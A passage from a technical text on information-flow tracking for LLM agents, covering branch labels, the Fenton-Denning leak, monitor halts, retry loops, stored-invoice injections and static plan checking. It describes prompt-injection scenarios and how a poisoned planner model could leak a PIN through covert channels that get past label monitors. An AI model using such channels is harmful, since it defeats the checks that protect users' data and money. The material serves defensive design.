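Staicu and colleagues tracked programs while they ran, which is closer to what a plan interpreter does. They measured label creep as the share of all assignments that stored a labelled value. This share was 45.4% lower on average when the tracker ignored branches. For browser scripts and programs with slow text-matching rules, including branches also required more than 2.5 times as many tracking operations. In an agent, these extra operations would take little time compared with the model's responses, so the additional refusals are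 the more serious problem.

Some alarms that Staicu and colleagues count as false would indicate real attacks on an agent. In one program, an untrusted query determines whether the program stores certain constants. A tracker that follows dependencies through branches labels those constants as untrusted. If the program later ran one of them as code, the tracker would raise an alarm. Staicu and colleagues would call the alarm false, because the attacker can control only whether the code runs, not what it contains. That is reasonable for code injection, where the attacker wants to supply the code, but in the rent plan the attacker only needs to control whether the call runs.

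The available figures for agents do not separate the effect of tracking dependencies through branches from other effects. Girrens and Wang check both data and control dependencies before a plan runs, and their agent completes far fewer tasks with the checks on. They attribute this mainly to plans that pass untrusted tool outputs to more sensitive actions, which tracking data dependencies alone would also catch. Stanley and colleagues report that excessive labels caused no failures in their set of 20 tasks, although GAAP tracks dependencies through branches. But GAAP enforces only confidentiality and can ask the user about a disclosure instead of refusing it, so some of the effect appears as extra questions rather than failed tasks.

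Endorsement can keep a legitimate branch working. If the user has left the decision about the rent to the email, the planner model can endorse the condition:

```python
if endorse(due) == "yes":
    send_money(to="landlord", amount=900)
```

The payment then runs under a trusted program-counter label, while other untrusted conditions in the plan still restrict the calls that depend on them. An interpreter that tracks only data dependencies exempts every branch from such restrictions, including branches that the user never agreed to let untrusted data control.

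## Assignments in a branch that was not taken

The program-counter label misses assignments that the plan skips. Here is the plan with two recipients again, this time with a default instead of an `else`:

```python
email = get_latest_email()
topic = ask_quarantined("Is this about sales or support?", email)
recipient = "dana@example.com"
if topic == "support":
    recipient = "omar@example.com"
send_email(to=recipient, attachment=report)
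```

Both versions choose the same recipient for every email. In the earlier version, `recipient` became untrusted on both paths, so the policy refused the call whatever the email was about. In this version, if the email is about support, the interpreter runs the assignment under the label {U} and the policy refuses the call. But if the email is about sales, the interpreter skips the assignment, so `recipient` keeps the label { } and the report goes to Dana. A stranger who wants Dana to get the report only has to write about sales. Both versions are ordinary Python, so the protection depends on how the planner model happens to write the choice.

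### The Fenton-Denning program

A classic program uses two skipped assignments to copy a secret into a variable that stays public on every run. According to Garby and colleagues, Fenton described the leak in 1974, Denning rewrote it as conventional code in her 1976 paper, and others rediscovered it decades later. In this version, `balance` has the label {S} and `threshold` is public:

```python
tmp = True
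rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to="observer@example.com", body="rich!")
```

The table shows the value and label of each variable after each step, in an interpreter that uses a program-counter label:

| After | High balance: `tmp` | High balance: `rich` | Low balance: `tmp` | Low balance: `rich` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first two lines | True, { } | True, { } | True, { } | True, { } |
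| `if balance > threshold` | False, {S} | True, { } | True, { } | True, { } |
| `if tmp` | False, {S} | True, { } | True, { } | False, { } |
| `if rich` | unchanged | unchanged, message sent | unchanged | unchanged, no message |

With a high balance, the plan skips `rich = False`, so `rich` never gets the secret label of `tmp`. With a low balance, the plan skips `tmp = False`, so `tmp` is still public when the plan branches on it, and the assignment to `rich` runs under a public program-counter label. In both cases, `rich` ends up public, and its value shows whether the balance is above the threshold and determines whether the message is sent.

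A plan with a single branch, which set `rich` to False directly when the balance was low, would still leak information, because the message would go out only for high balances. But `rich` would be secret in the low-balance run, so the plan could not send its value. With two branches, `rich` is public in both runs, and the plan can pass it to any tool. A plan could repeat these steps in a loop to copy a whole PIN into public variables, one bit at a time. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, warn that labels that change during a run can open a high-bandwidth covert channel if designers add them naively.

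CaMeL's interpreter has this flaw. Garby and colleagues found that it blocks the direct version of the plan but lets the message through when the plan uses `tmp` and `rich`.

### A claim about pairs of runs

Noninterference is the property that this program violates. Write d₁ =ʟ d₂ if two sets of data agree on everything an observer may see, and P(d) for what the observer sees when plan P runs on data d. The plan satisfies noninterference if, for all d₁ and d₂,

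d₁ =ʟ d₂ implies P(d₁) = P(d₂)

Suppose the threshold is 1,000, the balance is 5,000 in d₁ and 50 in d₂, and everything else is the same. The observer is not allowed to see the balance, so the two sets of data look identical to them, yet they receive a message in one run and none in the other. This one pair shows that the plan leaks, but proving that a plan does not leak requires an argument that covers every pair.

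Many security rules are simpler than noninterference. For example, "Never email an address outside the company" applies to each run separately, so an interpreter can enforce it by checking each call as it comes. Noninterference compares what happened with what would have happened if the secret had been different, and a single run shows only what happened.

A small change to the program makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose the second branch assigns to an unrelated variable:

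```python
if tmp:
    note = False
```

The changed plan always sends the message, so the message reveals nothing about the balance. When the balance is high, both plans skip this assignment and execute the same statements with the same values and labels. An interpreter that tracks only executed statements therefore has to treat the two runs alike, even though the message leaks the balance only in the original plan.

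Running each plan twice, with balances that lead to different branches, would show what the branch not taken would have assigned. But calls to tools such as `send_money` would then take effect twice, and a quarantined model might give different answers for reasons unrelated to the balance.

### The assumptions behind the leak

The leak follows from four assumptions about the interpreter:

- It takes account only of statements that run.
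- It changes a variable's label only when the plan assigns to that variable.
- It releases a message if the arguments and the program-counter label are public.
- It lets the plan continue after an assignment in a secret branch.

With a high balance, `rich = False` does not run, so `rich` stays public and the plan sends the message. With a low balance, nothing marks `tmp` as secret, so the plan sets `rich` to False and finishes without sending anything. To prevent the leak, a designer must drop at least one of the assumptions.

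The interpreter could keep the program-counter label raised for the rest of the plan after any secret branch. Both runs evaluate `balance > threshold`, so everything after it would run under {S}, and the policy would block the message. However, every later call would then be secret, including the final call, which would otherwise be public, and any calls that have nothing to do with the balance. This is also the main weakness of labelling a whole conversation.

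Another option is to fix each variable's label in advance. If `tmp` is public for the whole plan, the interpreter rejects any assignment to it in a secret branch. If `tmp` is secret throughout, the branch on `tmp` is secret in both runs, and `rich` has to be secret too. This is safe, but someone has to choose a label for every variable before the plan runs. A planner model would also have to use separate variables for a public greeting and a later private address, instead of reusing one.

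### Stopping the plan

Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, keep changeable labels but stop some runs. Their method is for languages such as JavaScript, where analysing a program in advance is difficult. The check is now known as no-sensitive-upgrade: a program may not assign to a public variable in a secret branch. In the short Python interpreter, it takes two extra lines:

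```python
def run_assign(node, variables, pc):
    name = node.targets[0].id
    value, label = evaluate(node.value, variables)
    if name in variables and not pc <= variables[name][1]:
        raise Halt("assignment to a less restricted variable")
    variables[name] = (value, label | pc)
```

For Python sets, `<=` tests whether one set is contained in another, so the condition checks whether the program-counter label may flow to the variable's current label.

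With a high balance, the interpreter halts at `tmp = False`, because {S} may not flow to { }. With a low balance, the plan finishes without sending a message. The observer receives nothing in either case. The public label on `tmp` is now justified, because `tmp` is True in every run that gets past the first branch.

The check also stops harmless plans. Consider a plan that tells the user about their own account:

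```python
status = "fine"
if balance < 0:
    status = "overdrawn"
show_user(status)
```

The user is allowed to know the balance, but no-sensitive-upgrade stops the plan whenever the account is overdrawn, even if the plan never used `status` again.

A year later, *Permissive dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2010) proposed permissive upgrade, a check that stops fewer plans. It allows the assignment but marks the variable as "partially leaked", which means that the variable contains private data and that its label may be private in one run and public in another, where the assignment did not happen. The plan may copy the variable or compute with it, and the results carry the mark too. The interpreter halts if the plan branches on a marked value, because the other run would treat the same branch as public.

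In the account example, the interpreter marks `status`, but the plan never branches on it, so the user sees the word "overdrawn". In the Fenton-Denning program, the interpreter marks `tmp` and halts at `if tmp`, one step later than before.

To avoid the halt, Austin and Flanagan add "privatization" operations to the program, which make a variable private at a given point in every run. They also infer where these operations are needed. Suppose the plan privatizes `tmp` just before branching on it. With a low balance, `rich = False` now runs under {S}, so the interpreter marks `rich` and halts at `if rich`. With a high balance, the plan skips that assignment, `rich` stays public and the plan sends the message. The plan must also privatize `rich` so that the interpreter treats the last branch as secret in both runs and the policy can refuse the message.

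The original version of permissive upgrade has only two labels, public and private. Austin and Flanagan indicate how to extend it to combinations of independent two-valued labels, which would cover { }, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. That extension would not cover a ranking with more levels, such as the four ranks of trust that Nikolaou and colleagues use in their checker for CaMeL plans. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to any lattice. The main difficulty was finding a definition of a partial leak that is safe but does not stop too many programs.

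### Raising labels on both branches

An interpreter does not have to ignore the statements that it skips. It has the whole plan, so at each branch it can look up every variable that either side could assign and raise the labels of all of them:

```python
def run_if(node, variables, pc):
    test, test_label = evaluate(node.test, variables)
    inner_pc = pc | test_label
    chosen = node.body if test else node.orelse
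    for statement in chosen:
        run(statement, variables, inner_pc)
    for name in assigned_names(node.body + node.orelse):
        if name in variables:
            value, label = variables[name]
            variables[name] = (value, label | inner_pc)
```

The function `assigned_names` searches both sides of the branch, including any branches nested inside them. In the Fenton-Denning program, `tmp` becomes secret after the first branch whether or not the plan changed it. The branch on `tmp` is then secret in both runs, so `rich` becomes secret too, and the policy blocks the message.

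| Interpreter | High balance | Low balance |
|---|---|---|
| Program-counter label only | message sent | finishes without a message |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | halts at `tmp = False` | finishes without a message |
| Permissive upgrade | halts at `if tmp` | finishes without a message |
| Labels raised on both branches | policy refuses the message | finishes without a message |

GAAP's rule has this effect because it gives the condition's label to every instruction between a branch and the point where the paths meet again, including those the plan skips. GAAP plans have no named variables, so instructions refer to the output of an earlier instruction by that instruction's number. A later instruction that refers to a skipped one therefore also gets the condition's label. Stanley and colleagues describe the tracking as sound and complete.

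The same rule is harder to apply in Python, where a branch can change data without assigning to a name. If the skipped branch contains `record[field] = value`, the interpreter may be unable to determine which field would have changed, so it has to raise the label of the whole record. If the branch contains `others.append(address)`, the interpreter has to raise the label of every variable that refers to the same list. If the branch calls a function, the interpreter also has to check for changes inside that function.

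Raising labels on both branches also adds false dependencies. A skipped branch may assign the value that the variable already has, or contain an assignment that could never run. The interpreter cannot rule these cases out because it has no values from the skipped branch.

### What a purely dynamic monitor cannot do

No-sensitive-upgrade and permissive upgrade are purely dynamic, so they use only the statements that run, whereas a static analysis examines the whole program before it runs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (2010) that, when labels can change during a run, no purely dynamic monitor can be sound and also accept every program that a standard static analysis of the same kind accepts.

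Two variants of the Fenton-Denning program, each with one assignment changed, show why. In the harmless variant from earlier, `if tmp` sets `note` instead of `rich`, so the plan always sends the message. In the other, `if balance > threshold` sets `note` instead of `tmp`, so `tmp` is always True, `rich` always becomes False, and the plan never sends the message. Neither variant reveals anything about the balance, and a static analysis can accept both because `rich` doesn't depend on the balance in either.

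The original program executes the same statements as the variant that always sends the message when the balance is high, and the same statements as the variant that never sends it when the balance is low. A purely dynamic monitor that lets both variants run normally must therefore let the original run normally for every balance, and the original then leaks. To prevent the leak, the monitor must interfere with at least one of the variants, even though both are harmless. Austin and Flanagan's two checks both stop the variant that always sends the message.

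Russo and Sabelfeld note that if labels are fixed in advance, the advantage reverses, and a sound dynamic monitor accepts more than a static analysis does. The monitor stops a forbidden assignment only if the plan reaches it, while the analysis rejects any program containing one that might run.

An interpreter that has the complete plan can avoid this limit by reading the branches it skips. But some agents execute code that is generated during the run. If a skipped branch would have asked a model for code and run it, the interpreter cannot list the variables that the code would have changed. LLMbda programs can generate code in this way, so Garby and colleagues track flows dynamically.

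### Stopping, errors and time

When a monitor halts a plan, the halt can itself reveal a secret. Under no-sensitive-upgrade, the Fenton-Denning program finishes only if the balance is low, so anyone who can tell whether the plan finished learns the answer. Most proofs about information flow allow this. They establish termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares two runs only if both finish:

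if d₁ =ʟ d₂ and P finishes on both, then P(d₁) = P(d₂)

If observers see results only at the end, a halted run shows them nothing except that it did not finish, which is at most one bit per run. If tools act immediately, one run can reveal much more. Suppose a hostile planner writes this plan, in which `pin` is a secret number between 0 and 9999:

```python
found = False
for guess in range(10000):
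    post_message("still working")
    if guess == pin:
        found = True
```

Under no-sensitive-upgrade, the interpreter halts at `found = True`. The earlier messages are public and have already gone out, so an observer can learn the PIN by counting them. If the interpreter instead raises labels on both branches, the plan sends 10,000 messages for every PIN, so an observer learns nothing from the count.

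For integrity, the exception for runs that do not finish can be more serious than it sounds. Here is the rent plan with payment as the default:

```python
pay = True
if due == "no":
    pay = False
if pay:
    send_money(to="landlord", amount=900)
```

The answer in `due` comes from an untrusted email. If the rent is not due according to the email, no-sensitive-upgrade halts the plan at `pay = False`. If the rent is due, the plan skips the assignment, `pay` stays trusted and the payment goes through. Every run that finishes makes the same payment, so the plan satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference, even though the sender of the email has decided whether the user pays. An interpreter that raises labels on both branches makes `pay` untrusted in both runs, and the policy blocks the payment. This is a strong reason to raise labels on both branches whenever the whole plan is available.

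Errors raise the same problem, because a plan that stops when `int(text)` fails reveals something about a secret `text`. A plan must not be able to catch a halt from the monitor as it would an ordinary error. Otherwise it could run the Fenton-Denning program, catch the halt and send a public message saying the balance is high. Garby and colleagues note that catching real information-flow errors like this would be unsound, and LLMbda does not allow it.

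Labels do not record how long a plan takes to run. Suppose a plan calls the quarantined model only if the balance is high, discards the answer, and then sends a fixed public message whatever the balance. The message arrives later when the balance is high. Stanley and colleagues report that calls to models take up nearly all of an agent's running time, so one extra call can delay the message enough for an outsider to measure. Preventing this would require making both branches take equally long, for instance by adding a dummy call to the shorter one.

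### What the LLMbda theorem says

In LLMbda, an `if` produces a value instead of assigning to variables, and that value gets the condition's label whichever branch runs. A program cannot reassign `tmp` or `rich`, but it can change its conversation with the model, which can serve the same purpose as those variables.

In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sends the model a message to remember that `x` is false. If a secret is true, the program sends another message to set `x` to true. It then requests the value of `x`. If the interpreter made the conversation secret only after the conditional message, the conversation would stay public when the secret was false, and the model's answer would reveal the secret. LLMbda instead applies the no-sensitive-upgrade rule to the conversation. It stops the program when it tries to send the conditional message, because {S} may not flow to the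 conversation's label { }. To avoid the halt, a program can fork the conversation and send the copy a message labelled secret before the branch. The copy is then secret whether the secret is true or false, and the main conversation stays public.

With this check in place, Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for every LLMbda program that does not use endorsement, including programs that generate and run code. This means that if two sets of inputs look the same to an observer, the outcomes also look the same to that observer, unless the observer can tell that the program did not finish. Runs that stop with an error count as unfinished.

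Because models answer at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the program stops without a result if the answer is "no" and a secret is true:

| Outcome | Secret is true | Secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 50% | 50% |
| "no" | 0% | 50% |
| does not finish | 50% | 0% |

The secret affects only whether the program finishes, so a termination-insensitive property should allow the program. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this does not work. In this example, 100% of the finished runs output "yes" if the secret is true and 50% if it is false, so the comparison would wrongly report a leak.

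Their final definition calls two sets of probabilities μ and ν compatible if there is a third set ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

for every visible outcome q. In the example, ω can give 50% to each answer, because the unfinished runs leave room for the missing "no". Now suppose the program always finishes and says "yes" 70% of the time if the secret is true and 50% if it is false. ω would have to give at least 70% to "yes" and 50% to "no", which adds up to 120%. The theorem rules such a program out.

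If a program always finishes, compatibility requires the two sets of probabilities to be identical. If it might not finish, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the differences for all visible outcomes) is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the first example, the distance is half of 50%, or 25%, which equals the average of 50% and 0%.

For the proof, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips a computation as soon as a label shows that the observer may not see its result, and returns an empty value instead. This version behaves identically for all inputs that look the same to the observer, and it gives each visible outcome at least as much probability as the real program does. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω for every pair of runs, so the proof does not compare each pair directly.

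### What the proof covers and assumes

A separate theorem connects the Lean interpreter to LLMbda's formal rules. It represents the model's replies as a table, filled in at random before the run, with an entry for each call and each possible conversation. If the interpreter looks up its replies in this table, it produces each outcome with exactly the probability the rules assign it.

This theorem assumes that each reply depends only on the current conversation and fresh randomness. The code that contacts the model over the network is outside the proof, and Lean treats it as an unknown function. A model service that remembered other conversations would break the assumption. A program could discuss a secret in a temporary fork, and the model could later repeat it in the public conversation, where it would not be labeled secret.

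The proof also treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. In Randori, the banking agent, each tool is a function that takes the state of the bank and returns a new state, and the observer sees the result only when the program finishes. If the program halts halfway, its changes are lost. Real emails and payments take effect immediately, so a plan like the one that counts up to the PIN could leak information through messages sent before it halts. Garby and colleagues list this simplification as a limitation and suggest modelling general interactions with outside systems. The theorem also covers only one run at a time, so an agent that retries a halted plan can leak another bit with each attempt.

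## Retries, new plans and stored data

Labels protect data only while the system tracks them. Agents often use ordinary code without labels to show error messages to the planner model, base new plans on earlier results and save data for later tasks. Garby and colleagues consider mistakes at the boundary between labelled data and this code more insidious than mistakes in the rules for single operations.

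### The loop around the interpreter

A plan can fail because the planner model misspelled a field name or because a policy refused a call. Many agents recover by showing the planner model the error and requesting a new plan:

```python
error = None
for attempt in range(20):
    plan = planner_model(request, error)
    error = run_with_labels(plan)
    if error is None:
        break
```

Every value inside `run_with_labels` has a label, but the loop is ordinary Python, so `error` has no label. The interpreter therefore treats the literals in the second plan as trusted and public, although the planner model wrote them after receiving information about the data through `error`. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL has a loop of this kind.

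When `int(text)` fails, Python's error message quotes `text`, so an attacker who writes an instruction where the plan expects a number could get that instruction to the planner model. Even an error without text reveals that the run failed. A retry loop outside the program catches halts that LLMbda does not let the program itself catch.

Proofs of termination-insensitive noninterference allow one such bit to leak per run, and Bichhawat and colleagues state that this includes the bit leaked when the monitor's own check halts the run. A program that produces output before it stops can reveal more, as in the plan that posts messages while counting up to a PIN. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues proved in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that a program satisfying termination-insensitive noninterference can do no better than such a brute-force search in a single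 run. If the secret is a random 16-digit number, a program that posts a million messages has a one in ten billion chance of reaching it. Programs that stop with an uncaught error can leak in the same way as programs that run forever.

Repeated runs are much more efficient. Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security* (2011), give this example, in which `h` is secret and the attacker chooses `l`:

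```
while h && l do skip
```

Here `&&` compares the two numbers bit by bit. If `l` has a single bit set to 1, the program runs forever when `h` has a 1 in the same position and finishes otherwise. Each run reveals one bit of `h`, and the attacker can choose a different bit each time, so a 16-digit number takes 54 runs. Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried a leak of this kind in Jif, a version of Java that checks information flow, and extracted about one bit per second, fast enough to get a credit card number within a minute.

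Running the same program again with the same inputs reveals nothing new, so an attacker must be able to change the inputs to learn more. Birgisson and Sabelfeld therefore prevent secret data and attacker-controlled data from jointly determining whether a program finishes. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) also considers who can cause a program to stop, and argues that an application might accept a small leak caused by a poor phone signal but not one caused by an attacker.

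The planner model writes a new plan for each retry, so each attempt can reveal a different piece of private data. A poisoned planner model could write a plan that triggers a policy error if the first bit of a PIN is 1 and an ordinary error if it is 0, then test the second bit with the next plan, and so on. Each run would leak no more than the proofs allow, but after 14 attempts the planner model would have enough information to work out any four-digit PIN. It could then write the PIN into the next plan as a literal, which the interpreter would label public.

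### Censoring, planning once and practising

CaMeL keeps the loop and censors the error messages. This can keep an attacker's text away from the planner model, but Garby and colleagues point out that it has no formal guarantee. How much can still leak depends on how many kinds of failure the planner model can tell apart. If all failures look alike and a success ends the loop, 20 attempts have only 21 possible outcomes, which can convey about 4.4 bits. If the planner model can tell a policy error from an ordinary one, there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 failures, which can convey 20 bits.

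SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, has no such loop. It calls the planner model once per request and checks the plan before running it. If the plan is malformed, fails the check or stops with an error, the request fails.

This also prevents the planner model from adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. Suppose an interpreter has the string fault that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, and a policy refuses `send_email(to=address, ...)` because the address is untrusted. An honest planner model that receives the refusal might try `to=f"Bob <{address}>"` next, and the faulty interpreter would accept it. Each additional attempt makes the planner model more likely to find such a gap by accident.

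The disadvantage is that a trivial mistake, such as a wrong field name, ends the request. The user can still reword the request and send it again, which is also a retry, but one that a person decides to make.

Randori, a banking agent from Garby and colleagues, keeps the retries but moves them to a practice phase. The planner model writes a plan, and the agent runs it on an invented bank account with invented files. If the plan fails, the planner model receives the error and tries again. Because the practice phase uses no real data, the errors can't reveal a secret or contain an attacker's text, so they need no restrictive labels. Once a plan works, the agent runs it on the real account.

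Garby and colleagues arrived at this design because they wrote the whole agent in LLMbda, including the loop. If an attempt on real data had read an untrusted file and failed, the file's label would have passed to the conversation and then to the next plan, which could no longer have made a payment. CaMeL's developers, working in Python, were able to leave the loop outside the tracking, whereas LLMbda tracks it automatically.

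Practice also avoids repeated effects. If a plan pays a bill and then fails on a later line, a retry on the real account may pay the bill twice. In the practice phase, the agent can discard the invented account and start again.

However, the invented data has to resemble the real data. A plan tested on an invented bill with the amount in the first line may fail on a real bill with a different layout. Practice runs also can't reveal policy violations, because all the invented data is trusted and information-flow errors never occur. A plan that works in practice runs may still have its payment refused in the real run. Finally, someone has to write a simulated version of every tool, which was feasible for Randori's eleven banking tools but would be much harder for a web browser.

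### Writing a new plan after reading data

These three methods deal with plans that fail. Some tasks need a second plan even when the first succeeds, because the next step depends on what the agent has read. In GAAP, Stanley and colleagues handle this with an instruction called `multishot_call`, which ends the current plan and has the planner model write a new one using a message and any results the old plan passes on.

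GAAP treats the company that runs the planner model as an outside party, so it first checks whether the user allows that company to receive those results. It then adds the results' labels to every call in the new plan. If the new plan also ends with a `multishot_call`, the labels keep accumulating until the task ends.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip. The first plan reads the itinerary and a medical letter, and sends the letter to the travel insurer. It passes only the itinerary to the planner model, so every call in the second plan has the label "itinerary". If the second plan books a taxi to an address that the user typed, GAAP still checks whether the taxi company may learn about the itinerary, because the itinerary could have affected the planner model's choice. It does not check the medical letter, because the planner model never received it.

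GAAP also records signals that an unlabelled retry loop misses. When it refuses a call, it labels the error, and the label stays attached if the plan passes the error to the planner model. If a branch determines whether to request a new plan, the label on the branch's condition carries over too. The planner model can react to a failure, but the restrictions on the data that caused the failure still apply to the new plan.

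The planner model has to write the message for the next round into the first plan, before any results are available. In one test, Stanley and colleagues' agent had to buy the contents of a shopping cart. To prevent a double purchase, the planner model wrote that the next plan must never repeat the checkout. The shop then asked for a one-time code and a second attempt, so the agent could not complete the purchase. A message that left open whether to repeat the checkout would have avoided this, but nothing in the first round indicated that the shop would ask for a code.

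GAAP has no integrity rules, so an injection in the returned text can take over the new plan. GAAP only limits where that plan can send private data. A system that also protected integrity would have to mark every call in the new plan as untrusted, and its policies would block many of the actions the plan was meant to take.

### Labelling everything the model has read

FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, works without a complete plan. Its planner model chooses one call at a time, and each call inherits the label of the model's context, which is everything the model has received so far. Results left in unopened variables do not affect this label. Girrens and Wang explain that FIDES also checks the labels of a call's arguments.

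In both FIDES and GAAP, the planner model can leave data unread, and whatever it does read restricts all its later calls. A program in GAAP can do more with unread data than is possible in FIDES. It can loop over a hundred files, send each to a quarantined model, branch on the answers and return a single value. In FIDES, the planner model can respond to each result as it arrives, so it does not have to write instructions for situations it can't foresee.

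The context label is also conservative, because it marks a call as possibly influenced by an email even if the planner model ignored the email. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead try to estimate which sources did influence a call. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log after an agent's run, including the agent's prompts, reasoning, tool calls and stored data. It builds a graph that connects each source to the places where the agent later used or saved content from it.

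For each consequential call, NeuroTaint first compares the arguments with earlier sources, checking for both shared words and similar meaning so that it can recognise passages the agent has paraphrased. If it finds no match, it tests whether the call would still have happened without the source. In one example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit findings to an outside address before running any code. The findings the agent sends contain none of the attacker's text. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral content, and the change in the agent's behaviour shows that the result caused the call.

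Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. Its combined score was 0.93, against 0.52 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow it was designed to find. FIDES is meant to block calls that untrusted data could have influenced, but the benchmark counts its warning as an error if the data had no actual influence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list both systems as preprints that have not been peer reviewed and advise more caution about results in this area.

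NeuroTaint also reads the log only after the email has gone out, so it can't prevent the harm. Its estimates can help an investigator find which web page caused a leak. If they were used to decide which calls to allow, they would have the same weakness as other statistical labels.

### From Monday's invoice to Tuesday's payment

An attack in stored data can take effect days later. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. An attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, along with an instruction to the agent. On Tuesday, the user writes "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

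The invoice can now cause harm in two ways. If Tuesday's planner model reads the stored text, the instruction in it can change the plan. If the planner doesn't read it, the agent may follow a correct plan and still pay the attacker. An agent that starts each day with no labels has no record that the account number came from an untrusted invoice.

SPA stores each result as an artifact with three parts. In the Python of the earlier examples, Monday's plan could be:

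```python
invoice = get_invoice("Acme")
details = ask_quarantined("Find the account number and amount.", invoice)
```

SPA would store `details` like this:

| Part of the artifact | Content | Does Tuesday's planner model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value | the account number and amount | no |
| Label | {U} | no |
| Description | the fields, their types, what they mean, why the plan needed them and which request produced them | yes |

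Monday's planner model wrote the explanations in the description before any tool ran, so they can't contain text from the invoice. They tell Tuesday's planner model that payment details for Acme are available. It can then write a plan that uses them without reading them:

```python
details = retrieve("acme_payment_details")
send_money(to=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The first line loads the value and restores its label. If `send_money` requires a trusted recipient, SPA rejects the plan. Both the hidden contents and the stored label are necessary, as the alternatives show:

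| What the agent carries over from Monday | The instruction on the invoice | The attacker's account number |
|---|---|---|
| full text, no label | can change Tuesday's plan | receives the payment |
| full text, with its label on every later call | can change the plan, but the calls are untrusted | policy refuses the payment |
| description only, no label | does not reach the planner model | receives the payment |
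| description only, label stored with the value | does not reach the planner model | policy refuses the payment |

There is still little evidence that hiding the stored values prevents attacks. When Girrens and Wang turned off label checks and let later planner models see the stored values, the share of successful attacks rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They note that their attack was a weak test because few of the planted instructions targeted later requests.

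SPA would also block payment of a genuine invoice, since the label is the same whoever wrote the account number. SPA labels the whole artifact, so the amount is untrusted too. Girrens and Wang suggest adding labels for individual fields and a limited form of endorsement. Until those are added, the user would have to type the account number on Tuesday or have it in a trusted list of payees.

SPA stores artifacts only after a request succeeds, so a missing artifact can still reveal to a later planner model that the earlier run failed. This unlabelled signal is small for one failure, as with retries, but could add up over many related requests.

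### What outside services have already been told

SPA can restore a label only if the data stayed in its own store, but data often leaves the agent and comes back from an outside service. GAAP uses its disclosure log to label such replies, as with the airline's check-in confirmation. Each log entry records a private item, the outside party that received it, and the time and arguments of the call.

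The log also covers files. If one task writes the user's social security number to a file, GAAP labels the contents "social security number" when another task reads that file a week later. A disclosure that the user allowed "just once" stays in the log, because the recipient still has the data.

Suppose GAAP handles the Acme invoice, and Monday's plan saves the payment details to a file. On Tuesday, GAAP detects invoice data in the file and asks the user whether it may be sent to the bank. A user who wants to pay the bill will say yes, and the attacker receives the money. The log tracked the invoice correctly, but the user needed to know who had supplied the account number, and GAAP asked about who may learn it.

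The log contains only disclosures made through GAAP. If the user uploads a passport to an airline's website by hand, the log doesn't record it. GAAP still labels the airline's replies as coming from the airline and prompts the user before passing them on, but it can't warn the user that a reply may include the passport number. The log also grows without limit. Stanley and colleagues suggest storing it more compactly and marking entries that have expired or no longer matter.

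A similar gap can affect integrity. Suppose Monday's plan in SPA uses a tool to write the account number into the user's own notes, which the developer has marked as a trusted source. When Tuesday's plan reads the notes, the account number is labelled as trusted, even though it came from the attacker's invoice. GAAP's log would not prevent this, because it records private items but not how far to trust them. Developers can prevent it by applying the same label to writes as to reads, so that a plan may write only trusted data to any place that later plans will read as trusted.

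## Checking the plan before it runs

An interpreter checks each call when execution reaches it. Because the planner model usually finishes writing the plan before any tool runs, software can also analyse its text and reject the plan before the first call. This is static analysis, whereas tracking labels during the run is dynamic analysis.

In the plan for Bob, the text alone shows that the recipient will come from the notes, but not who may read the document, because the notes will determine which document it is. An interpreter has that information by the time it reaches line 5, but only for the path the plan took.

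| Information | Static analysis | Tracking during the run |
|---|---|---|
| what each branch would do | available | only for branches that run |
| whether a required step is missing | available | only once the plan ends |
| the address that the quarantined model returns | not available | available |
| who may read a file at this moment | not available | available |
| who wrote a calendar entry | not available | available |

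### From a plan to a map of its possible runs

CaMeLoT, the checker by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before CaMeL's interpreter runs it. Like the interpreter, it first parses the plan into a syntax tree. It then divides the tree into four kinds of region: tool calls, assignments that only compute something, branches and loops. A tool call inside another call's arguments becomes a separate region before the outer call. CaMeLoT also matches each argument to its name in the tool's definition, so it treats `send_direct_message(email, body)` and `send_direct_message(recipient=email, message=body)` alike.

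CaMeLoT builds a finite-state machine from the regions that maps the plan's possible runs. Each state is a point in the plan, with arrows to the states that could come next. A branch has an arrow for each side, and the two sides later meet again. A loop has one arrow into another pass and one arrow out. CaMeLoT attaches facts to the states, such as which tool is running, which tools have already run, and whether each argument is trusted, based on its four ranks from trusted data down to quarantined-model output.

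Developers write the rules in computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for statements about all the ways a run could continue. Three forms cover most of the rules:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG p | on every path, p is true in every state |
| AF p | on every path, p becomes true at some point |
| A[p U q] | on every path, p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |

A model-checking program called nuXmv then examines the whole state machine. It either confirms a rule or returns a counterexample, a path that breaks the rule. CaMeLoT rewrites the counterexample in plain English and has the planner model repair the plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out.

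### A three-line example

Nikolaou and colleagues demonstrate the method with a plan that looks for Bob's address in a channel's messages and then writes to him:

```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
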